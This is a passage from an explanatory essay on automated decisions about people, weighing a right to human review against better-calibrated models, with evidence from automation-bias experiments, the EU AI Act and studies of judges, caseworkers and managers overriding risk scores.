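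The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after leaving the European Union, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with new rules that took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits, closer to the old ones, still apply to decisions that use especially sensitive information such as health or ethnicity. A British lender has therefore gained much more freedom than a home care agency that scores people on weight loss and oxygen use.

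Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Regulators had already partly defined the phrase. Guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all relevant data. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office has given similar guidance and expects reviewers to weigh factors beyond the model's recommendation. An employee who can see only Ms Ortiz's score and a button marked "approve" would fail these tests. One who can read her letter from the hospital and change the result would probably pass, though it is harder to tell from outside whether he ever does so.

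Many other governments have endorsed the general idea. *The right to human decision*, a paper on the proposals, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay alongside the European Union. Much of this support is in ethics guidelines, which are easier to endorse than a right that people can enforce in court.

### A better model instead of a human decision

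The legal scholar Aziz Huq thinks these governments are promising the wrong thing. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when one official made the effort to investigate. Huq argues that a right has to be judged by all the decisions it would change, including the correct ones, whereas most people conclude from Taylor's case that everyone in her position should be able to reach such an official.

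Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 applicants and 100 of those refusals are wrong. All 1,000 appeal to a reviewer who corrects 60% of the wrong refusals but reverses 10% of the right ones. She fixes 60 mistakes and makes 90 new ones, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 100 to 130. Even a fairly good reviewer can increase the number of errors when most of the decisions she reviews are correct.

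This count gives both kinds of error equal weight. At the four-to-one ratio that Mrs Lane's agency uses, appeals would cut the harm from mistakes from 400 units to 40 × 4 + 90 = 250, so the agency should allow appeals. Huq's argument is stronger where reversing a correct decision does great harm, as when a judge releases a man who then commits a violent crime, or where money for one applicant comes out of another's share.

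He also doubts that the right people would appeal. Those with money, education and time are more likely to appeal, whether or not they have a good case, and some will invent facts that a reviewer can't easily check. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine’s decision does you wrong* makes the same point about students who challenge their grades, and predicts that individual appeals would produce more regressive results than an error-prone machine. An agency could reduce this problem by helping people to appeal, but that help would cost money.

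An appeal also would not help where the law already lists the facts that count. A driver caught above a fixed speed limit gains nothing by explaining that the road was empty. If a model leaves out an important fact, Huq would rather add it for everyone than rely on each person to raise it.

His alternative is a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". He uses the term more broadly than statisticians do, to mean that the model should not rely on flawed data, should meet the industry's usual standards of performance and should respect privacy, equality and fair procedure. Taylor could complain that the background check was a bad system, and a successful complaint would also help other people subject to it. He would keep models out of decisions that involve moral judgement or where there is nothing suitable to predict.

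Huq cites American federal sentencing as evidence that discretion can make things worse. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory instead of binding. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Larger differences don't prove that the sentences became less just, since some judges may have been responding to real differences between defendants. But a defendant whose sentence depends more on which judge he gets is hardly receiving more of the individual attention that Cen and Raghavan want.

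Some exceptions will never appear in enough records to improve a model. This is the best reply to the suggestion that developers should collect more data until the model catches the exceptions, which Binns (2018) considers in *Imagining Data, Between Laplace's Demon and the Rule of Succession*. A bank that refuses everyone with missed payments, for example, will never learn that people like Ms Ortiz would repay their loans.

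The two rights can also support each other. Huq accepts that reviewing individual cases, alongside audits, may help reveal faults in a system. If twenty applicants send hospital letters to the bank, the bank has good reason to change the form. But the change may take a year, and Ms Ortiz could lose her house in the meantime, so she needs somebody to be able to reopen her case as well as a right to a better model.

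### People generalise too

A sceptic may doubt that people judge each case individually. A judge who thinks that men with steady jobs tend to stay out of trouble is generalising from other men, as a model does, but from fewer of them. Cen and Raghavan accept that people rely on averages and rules of thumb, but reply that different people make different mistakes, whereas a model can repeat the same mistake wherever it is used.

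Suppose five employers each have a 40% chance of overlooking a good candidate. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five overlook her is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If all five use the same model, with the same 40% chance of error, the chance is 40%. This is a strong argument against sharing a model in hiring and lending, where people can try elsewhere. It is weaker when employers share a prejudice, because their mistakes are then not independent. It doesn't apply to Mr Cole, who has only one judge.

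Another reply is that people can respond to a reason nobody anticipated. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions rely too heavily on what can be counted, and that leaving out the rest changes the nature of the decision. When a bank replaces its loan officers with a model, it stops asking whether Ms Ortiz is a reliable person who was ill and asks only how people with three missed payments usually behave, though it may believe it is answering the same question more cheaply. However, Solove and Matsumi also warn that people often perform badly when they review a model's output, so adding a loan officer at the end isn't enough.

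Binns replies that people are free to choose, so even if everyone else with the same recorded facts has defaulted, the next person might not. In an experiment he ran with colleagues, one participant objected to a loan refusal based on other borrowers because the applicant "isn't the same person". This freedom is a good reason not to treat a prediction as a fact about someone, but a less convincing reason to prefer a human prediction, since a loan officer doesn't know what Ms Ortiz will choose to do either.

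Huq rejects the broad objection to generalising about people, but accepts a narrower one about holding them responsible for past acts. Suppose 90% of the people at an address one night took part in a robbery. That figure would be the same whether or not a particular visitor took part. If a court punished him because of that figure, he would have gained nothing by staying out of the robbery, so the punishment would not deter anyone in his position. Evidence that he carried the stolen goods is different, because it depends on what he did.

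A judge sentencing Mr Cole may consider both what he deserves for the burglary and what he might do next. A good enough score could help the judge assess what he might do next. It has no bearing on what he deserves, because even a perfect forecast that he would commit another burglary would not make him more to blame for this one. The Wisconsin court recognised this when it called risk tools a poor fit for deciding how long or severe a sentence should be.

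## The case against relying on a human reviewer as the safeguard

Article 22 and the *Loomis* ruling both depend on somebody noticing when a score is wrong and acting on it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that people usually can't do this. It also argues that the promise of review does harm, because it lets officials adopt a model they would otherwise have had to defend.

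Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other papers on how people should oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 does. Another 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, including all ten of the papers he found on the Allegheny child welfare model and on risk scores in American criminal justice. The other seven call for "meaningful" oversight, which broadly means a reviewer who can overrule the model, understands how it works and weighs everything relevant. According to Green, none of the seven defines the term precisely. Legislators rarely cite evidence that review works, and when they mention research on how people use algorithms, they usually do so to warn that people rely on algorithms too much.

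Part of his explanation comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described the "ironies of automation" in 1983. An organisation installs a machine because it does a job better than the operator, then asks the same operator to check the machine's work. Mrs Lane's assessor may find it harder to judge whether the score of 0.25 is right than to make her own estimate. This argument is weaker when the assessor has information that the model lacks, such as the daughter's plan to move abroad.

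### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. It can make people overlook a problem because the machine raised no alert, or follow bad advice even when the evidence in front of them contradicts it.

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested whether reviewers step in when it matters most. They asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how American high school students had ranked in a national mathematics test. Each participant saw 20 short profiles, each with nine facts about a student, and received recommended answers from either a statistical model or another person. The researchers chose recommendations that were almost identical across the two sources. For 108 participants the recommendation was final, while the other 184 could change it.

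Participants who could change the recommendations did so 63% of the time, so they were not simply accepting them. But their final answers were slightly worse, missing the true rank by an average of 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 for participants who had to accept the recommendations. They changed the least accurate quarter of recommendations slightly less often than the rest (60% compared with 64%). When they did change those recommendations, they also moved them less, by 9.6 percentiles compared with 11.3 for the rest.

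These differences are small, and the participants had little chance of doing better because they had the same nine facts as the model, no experience of the task and no feedback. The experiment is good evidence that people can't find a model's worst errors by looking again at the same form, but it doesn't test an assessor who has visited the applicant.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, gave reviewers evidence that contradicted the machine. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain each judged three criminal cases after reading seven witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence. An invented AI system assessed two cases correctly and contradicted the witness statements in the third. Half the participants saw the system's assessment before judging the case, and the other half judged first.

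In the third case, where the assessment was wrong, 66.2% of people who judged before seeing it were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw it first. In the other two cases, where the assessment was correct, 35.1% of people who judged before seeing it were right both times, compared with 63.2% of those who saw it first. Correct advice therefore helped about as much as wrong advice hurt. The same willingness to be influenced lets a good model improve people's judgements and a bad one worsen them.

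The participants also had to confirm or change the system's assessment. Only 25 of the 150 ended up agreeing with its incorrect assessment, which suggests that most noticed something was wrong. But only 58 gave the answer the witnesses supported. The other 67 chose "medium", the one remaining option. An organisation that counted every override as a success would have recorded 125, more than twice the real number.

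Wrong AI recommendations can mislead professionals too. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a technical briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors data protection in EU institutions, describes a test in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, regardless of their experience. In another study, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients, and wrong recommendations with simple explanations made their choices less accurate.

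A 2025 experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, also described by the Supervisor, involved 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received advice from an AI system designed to reduce bias, some from an AI system not designed to do so, and some received no AI advice. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A reviewer may therefore leave a biased recommendation in place because it suits her employer, even if she doesn't particularly trust the system.

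Other results are more encouraging. In the 2026 admissions experiment by Lee and colleagues, showing experienced officers a higher or lower score made no clear difference to their decisions. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many faulty scores. Agudo and colleagues describe a study in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw the prediction of a program that they knew was 68% accurate. Only a minority changed their answers. So people don't always defer to machines, but ignoring a score doesn't mean they can tell when it is wrong.

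Agreement rates from working systems are harder to interpret. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Officials using RisCanvi, which predicts reoffending by prisoners in Catalonia, disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only about two in ten of the prisoners it classes as high risk go on to reoffend. High agreement might mean only that most cases are easy, but it limits how many errors reviewers can catch. If a tool were wrong in 10 of every 100 cases and officers overruled it in 5, they would miss at least 5 errors, and all 10 if the tool had been right in the 5 cases they overruled.

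### How the promise of review protects a weak tool

Green also argues that people accept poor models more readily when told that a person will check them. Sele and Chugunova found something similar on a small scale. When participants had to accept the recommendation, they chose the model over another person 66% of the time. When they could change it, they chose the model seven percentage points more often. Their confidence in their answers also rose from 41 to 48 out of 100, although the answers were worse.

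Green relies mainly on cases, since voters and officials may behave differently from students predicting test scores. Austria's public employment service praises its algorithm for jobseekers as objective and precise, but when critics point out its limits, the service describes it as a second opinion that staff must review. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a wrong facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers who used it, although the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

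Green finds the same problem in *Loomis* and thinks the court's demand for independent reasons contradicts itself. A score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and a judge has no reason to look at a score that can't change any. In his view, the court should have decided whether the tool was good enough for sentencing. An agency that expects its staff to correct a model often should likewise improve the model or stop using it.

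This argument is persuasive when the problem is a bad proxy, but less so when it is a fact too rare to put on a form. Green's cases also don't show what would have happened without the promise of review. Some agencies might have dropped the tool, but others might have used it with no checks.

### Justifying the tool before using it

Green proposes a two-stage process to shift attention from the person who checks each score to the officials who decide to use the model.

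In the first stage, the agency writes a report to justify the tool. It has to rule out uses that would be unacceptable however accurate the model was, which Green thinks include police facial recognition. It then considers how much discretion the decision needs and how far the evidence supports trusting the model. The table gives Green's suggested starting points.

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
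|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy model | The model decides all or most cases | People decide, with help from the model only if research shows a benefit |
| Untrustworthy model | People decide, with help from the model only if research shows a benefit | People decide without the model |

If people and the model will work together, the agency also needs evidence that the combination works. Green suggests testing it first on members of the public, who are cheap to recruit, and then on practitioners in a laboratory. After the launch, the agency should record overrides and check them for racial disparities. Besides showing that the model is accurate, the agency would have to show that its assessors made better decisions with the score than without it.

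In the second stage, the agency publishes the report and waits for approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. The council discusses the department's report at a public meeting and then votes. National agencies could adapt the American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains how it responded.

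Mrs Lane's agency would have to explain in public why it predicts emergency visits and why it sets its threshold for action at 0.20. An assessor handling one file can't change either choice. But elected councillors can approve a bad tool, especially a cheap one, and a report can become a formality.

The proposal also requires an agency to prove that a model improves its assessors' decisions, but lets it keep relying on the assessors without proving that their decisions are any good. Meehl's followers would object that the 136 studies give no reason to make unaided judgement the default. Green says that agencies should consider other reforms as well as the status quo, but he doesn't require the same proof for unaided judgement.

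### When the choice is whether to predict at all

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that for many systems the main decision comes before anyone designs a review. Their paper covers systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. Their definition excludes handwritten points tables, though they accept that the boundary can blur.

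They argue that such systems fail to deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers promise. One reason is that a good prediction may not show what to do, because the decision can change the outcome. A court that sets high bail because of a high risk score, for example, may make the defendant more likely to reoffend. Supporters of prediction sometimes compare these decisions to deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but a forecast is enough for that because carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain. Mrs Lane's score doesn't show how much home care would help her. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) also argues for designing and judging these systems as interventions instead of isolated predictions.

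Wang and colleagues raise six further objections:

- The proxy may differ from what the organisation cares about.
- The model may have learned from a different population. Some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, an American pretrial tool, have less than a tenth of the violent reoffending found in its training data, so its thresholds lead courts to detain too many people.
- The outcome may be hard for anyone to predict. The company Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but a later study found 0.63.
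- Errors may fall more heavily on some groups, and a technical correction leaves the causes of the disparity in place.
- People need a way to challenge decisions, which takes staff and explanations and so uses up the promised savings.
- People change their behaviour to suit the score. A proposed rule for allocating kidneys would have favoured patients expected to live longest after a transplant, which gave people with kidney disease less reason to protect their kidneys while young.

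A reviewer at the end of the process can do little about most of these problems. She can't tell from one file that the threshold suits some other county rather than hers, and hiring enough reviewers to hear every challenge would remove much of the reason for automating.

Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 documents, found 47 examples of such systems and studied eight, including COMPAS, the Allegheny tool, and products for hiring, lending and life insurance. They report evidence for all seven objections in all eight cases, but some of it comes from similar systems or from their own analysis, which makes the finding less conclusive. They chose the eight for their consequences, so the results don't show how common the failures are among the other 39.

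Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to justify these systems, and they provide 27 questions to answer first. The abstract of the 2024 journal version says predictive optimisation fails "on its own terms", while the 2023 draft called it "presumptively illegitimate". Both versions allow exceptions. They are much less worried about a travel agency that predicts who wants a holiday than about a court that predicts who will reoffend. They ask for more justification when the decision is severe, the person has no alternative, or the system imposes a burden instead of offering an opportunity.

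Sometimes a different policy would make prediction unnecessary. A court could help defendants get to their hearings instead of jailing those it expects to miss them. But when an agency can't avoid choosing between people, some of the seven objections also apply to its staff. An assessor also has to guess at an unpredictable future, and her biases are harder to measure than a model's. Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would cause serious harm, so the argument against a particular model depends on what would replace it.

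### What Article 14 and SB 947 ask of overseers

The European Union's AI Act instead tries to make review work. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, lending and public benefits, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, spot signs of malfunction and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

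The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the Act's high-risk duties, giving organisations more time to prepare. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as employment and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

California's SB 947 requires employers to check an automated recommendation to discipline or dismiss a worker before acting on it. How much this check protects the worker depends on what evidence the employer examines. A manager who reads only the software's summary is in much the same position as the participants who had only nine facts about each student. A manager who gathers evidence from elsewhere, such as the worker's own account, has some chance of finding a mistake.

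The Supervisor's briefing lists twelve assumptions about oversight that often prove false, several of which bear on these duties. It is useful for checking where a reviewer who meets the legal description might still fail. It doesn't interpret the law, and because it draws partly on Green, it isn't fully independent support for his view.

A reviewer can know about automation bias and still be subject to it. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the machine's output.

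A reviewer's formal authority to change a result may also have little effect in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could change the result, but the Supervisor reports that they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. Article 26's requirement that reviewers have authority and support would address this only if somebody checked how the office actually worked.

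The overseer's motives matter too, and a designer can't build those into the system. The Joint Research Centre found that staff favoured their company's interests. This is a particular worry for dismissals, because the manager who reviews the recommendation works for the employer that wants to act on it. The Supervisor recommends that where staff rely heavily on a system's advice, the organisation treat the system as if it made the decisions itself.

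### Better conditions for review

Defenders of human review can accept most of this evidence and still reject Green's conclusion. If reviewers fail because they are rushed, badly informed or afraid of their managers, the organisation can change those conditions. Researchers have tested some of these changes.

The best-studied way to improve human review is to have the reviewer commit to a judgement before she sees the model's. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment on pretrial risk in which people who did this were more accurate than those who saw the algorithm's answer first or not at all. In another experiment, people picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal, and those who answered before seeing the AI's choice did better when the AI was wrong.

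In Agudo and colleagues' first experiment, however, judging first lost much of its advantage once participants saw the wrong advice. After confirming or changing their judgement, 43.2% of those who had judged first were right, compared with 34.2% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a second experiment with 260 people and nine cases, judgements made before seeing wrong advice were again better. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, people who judged first rated the defendant's guilt at 18.1 out of 100 on average, compared with 28.2 among those who had already seen the wrong advice. An agency could get more from this method by recording the first judgement and sending disagreements to a second person, but it would save little time, since an assessor would have to work through every file before looking at the score.

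Research cited by the Supervisor found that practice with a system's failures reduced automation bias, though Green doubts that any training can eliminate it. Explanations have mixed results. One study cited by the Supervisor suggests that well-designed explanations can reduce over-reliance, particularly when the task is hard and the explanation is simple, but others found that explanations led people to trust wrong answers more. Some agencies require written reasons and a manager's approval for each override. Green lists this requirement among the measures researchers still need to evaluate, and it could easily discourage good overrides as well as bad ones.

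Green also argues that even perfect review would not make an unjust tool just. Critics of facial recognition object to mass surveillance, and catching every false match would only make the surveillance more effective. This is a good reason to decide whether a use is acceptable before improving its oversight. The argument is weaker against Mrs Lane's score, because few people would object in principle to an agency estimating who needs help at home.

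An agency could test its reviewers the way airport security tests baggage screeners, by inserting false images of dangerous items into the X-rays. It could give assessors 1,000 closed files whose outcomes it knows, including 50 whose scores it has deliberately made wrong. If they change 10 of the 50 wrong scores and 190 of the 950 sound ones, they have changed 20% of each, which is no better than picking files at random. If they change 40 of the wrong scores (80%) and 19 of the sound ones (2%), the agency has good evidence that review is working, at least for errors like the ones it planted.

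## Whether overrides make decisions better or worse

Planting errors in files tests whether assessors can find them. Researchers have also studied overrides in courts, firms and welfare offices, where nobody knows beforehand which scores are wrong. To judge their results, it helps to calculate first how often an override must be right to do any good.

### How often an override has to be right

If a wrong yes and a wrong no are equally bad, overriding a model's yes-or-no predictions helps only when the model is wrong in more than half of the cases staff choose. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions and gets 800 right. If staff override 100 of them at random, they will fix about 20 errors and spoil about 80 correct answers, which leaves 800 − 80 + 20 = 740 right. Staff who choose their cases with some skill will do better but can still do harm. If 40 of the 100 cases were errors, twice the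 usual rate, the total would be 800 − 60 + 40 = 780.

When one kind of error does more harm than the other, the break-even point falls for one kind of override and rises for the other. Mrs Lane's agency counts the harm of a missed case as 4 and of a needless care package as 1. If an assessor overrides refusals and is right in a share q of them, she prevents 4q of harm per override on average and causes 1 − q, so she does good on balance when q is above 1/5. If she overrides offers of care, she prevents q and causes 4(1 − q), so q has to be above 4/5.

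| What the assessor overrides | Harm prevented if she is right | Harm caused if she is wrong | Share that must be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either decision, with equal costs | 1 | 1 | More than 50% |
| A refusal of care | 4 | 1 | More than 20% |
| An offer of care | 1 | 4 | More than 80% |

An assessor who is right in only 30% of the refusals she overrides therefore still does more good than harm, even though a researcher who counted only correct decisions would call her overrides a failure.

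The 20% in the table is again the agency's threshold. A calibrated model refuses care only to people whose risk is below 20%, so granting care to refused applicants at random would do more harm than good. The assessor has to pick out people whose real risk is higher than their score. A fact as decisive as the professor's broken leg would easily be enough to justify an override, but most facts that staff act on are much weaker.

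### The outcomes nobody sees

Counting right and wrong overrides requires knowing what would have happened if each decision had gone the other way. A court finds out whether a released defendant commits another offence, but not what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It also affects child welfare. Carnegie Mellon University explains on a page about its work with Allegheny County that researchers can see whether an allegation was substantiated only if staff chose to investigate it. Similarly, an employer never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed.

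Suppose an algorithm recommends release for 100 defendants with the same score, and the judge releases 80 but jails 20 because of something in their files. Eight of the 80 (10%) later miss court or are arrested again. If the other 20 would have done so at the same rate, she jailed 18 people needlessly to stop two. But if the files revealed a real danger and 12 of the 20 would have missed court or been arrested again, most of her overrides were right. The court's records would be identical in both cases. Matching each jailed defendant with a released one who had the same score wouldn't help, because it would ignore whatever made the judge treat them differently.

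Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way around this problem in bail decisions. They studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges heard in a large mid-Atlantic American city between 2016 and 2020. Without a solution, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on what one assumed about the jailed defendants.

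The solution relies on the court's rota, which assigned judges to defendants almost at random within each shift. The judges therefore saw similar people, but some released over 95% of them and others little more than 70%. Suppose that judges who release 80% of defendants see misconduct by 13% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see misconduct by 14%. Extending this trend to a 100% release rate gives 15%, an estimate of the misconduct rate if the court released everybody. (These numbers are invented. The estimate for the real court was 14.7%.) Angelova and colleagues repeated this among defendants below each risk score to estimate the misconduct rate if the algorithm released only the safest 70%, the safest 80% and so on.

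They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 75% of defendants, her results are compared with those of releasing the 75% with the lowest scores. This separates mistakes from differences over how much risk to accept. A judge can do better or worse than the algorithm only by ranking defendants differently, so a lenient judge who ranks them exactly as it does will get the same result, however many of its recommendations she overrides.

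The method assumes the line continues straight to 100%. Angelova and colleagues also tried curved lines, and a line that stopped at the most lenient judge, beyond which they assumed the best case for the judges. In these versions, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm, compared with 90% in the main analysis.

### What most of the bail judges got wrong

The algorithm was a points table based on facts such as age, earlier arrests and pending charges. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. On average, the misconduct rate among people they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm would have produced at the same release rate. For a judge who releases 830 of every 1,000 defendants, that is about 20 more people who miss court or are arrested again.

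Angelova and colleagues estimate that 69% of the judges would have done better by releasing the same number of people at random. That figure has a wide margin of error, but other results also suggest that many judges were jailing the wrong people. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again, while an estimated 14.7% of all defendants would have done so if released. If both figures are right, the jailed defendants would have missed court or been arrested again less often than those released, but the 14.7% estimate is too uncertain to settle this.

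The estimates for individual judges were too noisy to identify exactly who was in the best 10%. The researchers therefore split the judges into those with at least a 90% chance of being worse than the algorithm and all the rest, so the stronger group probably includes a few who did not beat it. On average, the stronger group's misconduct rate was 1.5 points lower than the algorithm's, and the weaker group's was 3.5 points higher. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, so the difference was not just luck.

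The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on the facts the algorithm used. Both groups also had similar experience and political affiliations. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, which was the only clear difference in background.

The stronger and weaker judges differed in how they used details in their reports that the algorithm ignored. Weaker judges were more likely to jail people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact was a strong predictor of misconduct. They were also more likely to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or whose reports listed aggravating factors, although both did predict misconduct. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the stronger judges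 gave more to mental health, drug use and money.

Dawes's technique of building a model from a person's own decisions produces a similar result. The researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the facts the algorithm used. The weaker judges did worse than the model of their own decisions, as the Illinois graduate students had, so whatever else they considered made their decisions worse. The stronger judges did better than their model.

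Some of the stronger judges' advantage may have come from the conditions they set rather than from better prediction. They were about 13 percentage points more likely to order supervision and 9 points more likely to set conditions about drugs or alcohol, while weaker judges more often demanded money. If supervision keeps people out of trouble, the stronger judges improved outcomes as well as predicting them. That would still be a good reason to let them override the algorithm, though it would be little evidence that they can tell who is dangerous.

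We can learn little from the study about professionals who spend time with the person they are assessing. The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video, lasted less than five minutes and rarely included a question to the defendant. They never had the kind of conversation in which Mrs Lane's assessor learned about the daughter's move.

Not all algorithms beat judges. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in courts, describes an analysis of the Public Safety Assessment, an American pretrial tool. The tool's recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions and would have imposed cash bail unnecessarily in more cases.

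### Mistakes, and decisions with another aim

The bail study could treat every extra arrest as a mistake because the law gave judges only one aim, to release most people while keeping misconduct low. Sentencing judges have several aims. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied what happened when Virginia introduced risk scores for people convicted of felonies. According to The Washington Informer, they examined tens of thousands of convictions from 2000 to 2004, and the state adopted the scores in 2002, so they could compare sentences before and after.

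Judges responded to the scores, giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter sentences to people with low ones. But Stevenson and Doleac detected no gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment. In the 2019 version of their paper, they also report that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

Much of the disagreement concerned young people. Youth is a strong predictor of reoffending, and Virginia's table gave 13 points to anyone under 30, while an older person who had been to prison at least five times got only 9 for that record. But judges tended to be lenient with the young even when their scores were high. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, fewer people went to prison but young people got longer sentences.

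A study that assessed these overrides by reoffending alone would count each act of leniency towards a high-scoring 19-year-old as a bad prediction. But the judge may have predicted the risk accurately and thought that a 19-year-old deserved less punishment. This is a serious problem for any study of overrides that measures a single outcome, since it can't distinguish poor forecasting from a different view of what the decision is for.

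Other aims can also hide prejudice, though. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that when Virginia's judges departed from the scores, Black defendants tended to get longer sentences. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes a similar pattern in a separate study of more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in the state. Ho, who wrote the study, concluded that following the recommendations reduced both imprisonment and reoffending, but that judges seemed to apply them differently to Black defendants.

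Ho's conclusion about reoffending conflicts only partly with Stevenson and Doleac's. Advice to spare a low-risk offender from prison can work well when judges follow it, even though introducing scores changes little overall because judges often don't follow the advice.

In child welfare, overrides appear to have reduced a racial gap. Allegheny County adopted its screening tool in 2016 partly to make decisions less racially biased, but GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) reports that the tool's recommendations were more unequal than the workers' decisions. In the paper behind that post, Cheng and colleagues compared the shares of Black and white children whose cases would be investigated. The gap would have been 20 percentage points if the county had simply followed the tool, and was 9 points under the workers' decisions. In interviews,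 workers said they looked at the whole situation and allowed for things the tool misjudged.

A smaller gap doesn't prove that the decisions were better, because the workers could have narrowed it by missing Black children who were in danger or by investigating white families for no reason. The paper's findings on accuracy are more mixed. But more than half of all Black children in the United States go through a child protection investigation, twice the proportion of white children, and an unjustified investigation can do a family lasting harm. A county that takes that harm into account has good reason to value what the workers did, even if their predictions were no more accurate than the tool's.

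### Managers and probation officers who rarely learn the result

Private employers have an easier outcome to measure. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired people for a simple service job, similar to data entry or call centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. Managers saw the rating but could hire whom they liked. People hired with the test's help stayed about 25% longer, which was valuable because new hires received weeks of paid training and half of those who left did so within 99 days.

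The researchers then measured how often each of 445 managers went against the test. Suppose four green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each colour. She has put one yellow applicant ahead of three greens, which counts as three exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have put two applicants ahead of four greens, for a maximum of eight exceptions. Her exception rate is 3/8, or 0.375. The average rate in the study was 0.22.

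Managers with higher exception rates hired people who left sooner. A rate one standard deviation above the average went with stays 6% to 7% shorter. If managers had overridden the test only when they knew something useful, those who overrode it more should have hired better people.

Hoffman and colleagues also partly got around the selective labels problem by looking at applicants whom a manager passed over one month but who got a job at the same firm later. Greens who lost out to a red applicant stayed about 14% longer than the red applicant did, and yellows who lost out to a red stayed about 12% longer. For greens who lost out to a yellow, the difference was only 4% and could have been due to chance. The managers don't seem to have been accepting shorter stays in return for better workers, because their exceptions were no more productive per hour in the firms that recorded output.

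The study's weak point is that it includes hires but not job offers. A manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green one had turned her down would look as if she had ignored the test. The results held up when the researchers looked only at months with at least as many green applicants as jobs, so declined offers are less likely to be the whole explanation.

Two studies in corrections also found that overrides did not make risk predictions more accurate. Cohen and colleagues (2016) found that American federal probation officers changed about one in ten risk classifications, nearly always to a higher level. The people they moved up went on to reoffend at about the rate their original classification had predicted. In Ontario, Wormith and colleagues (2012) found that officers' overrides made a widely used risk tool less accurate, particularly for people convicted of sexual offences.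 Closer supervision may have prevented some offences among the people moved up, which would make the officers' judgement look worse than it was, but it can also uncover more offences, which would make their judgement look better.

The hiring managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues suggest telling managers how their hires turn out, or tying their pay to it. Such feedback is one of Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for skill.

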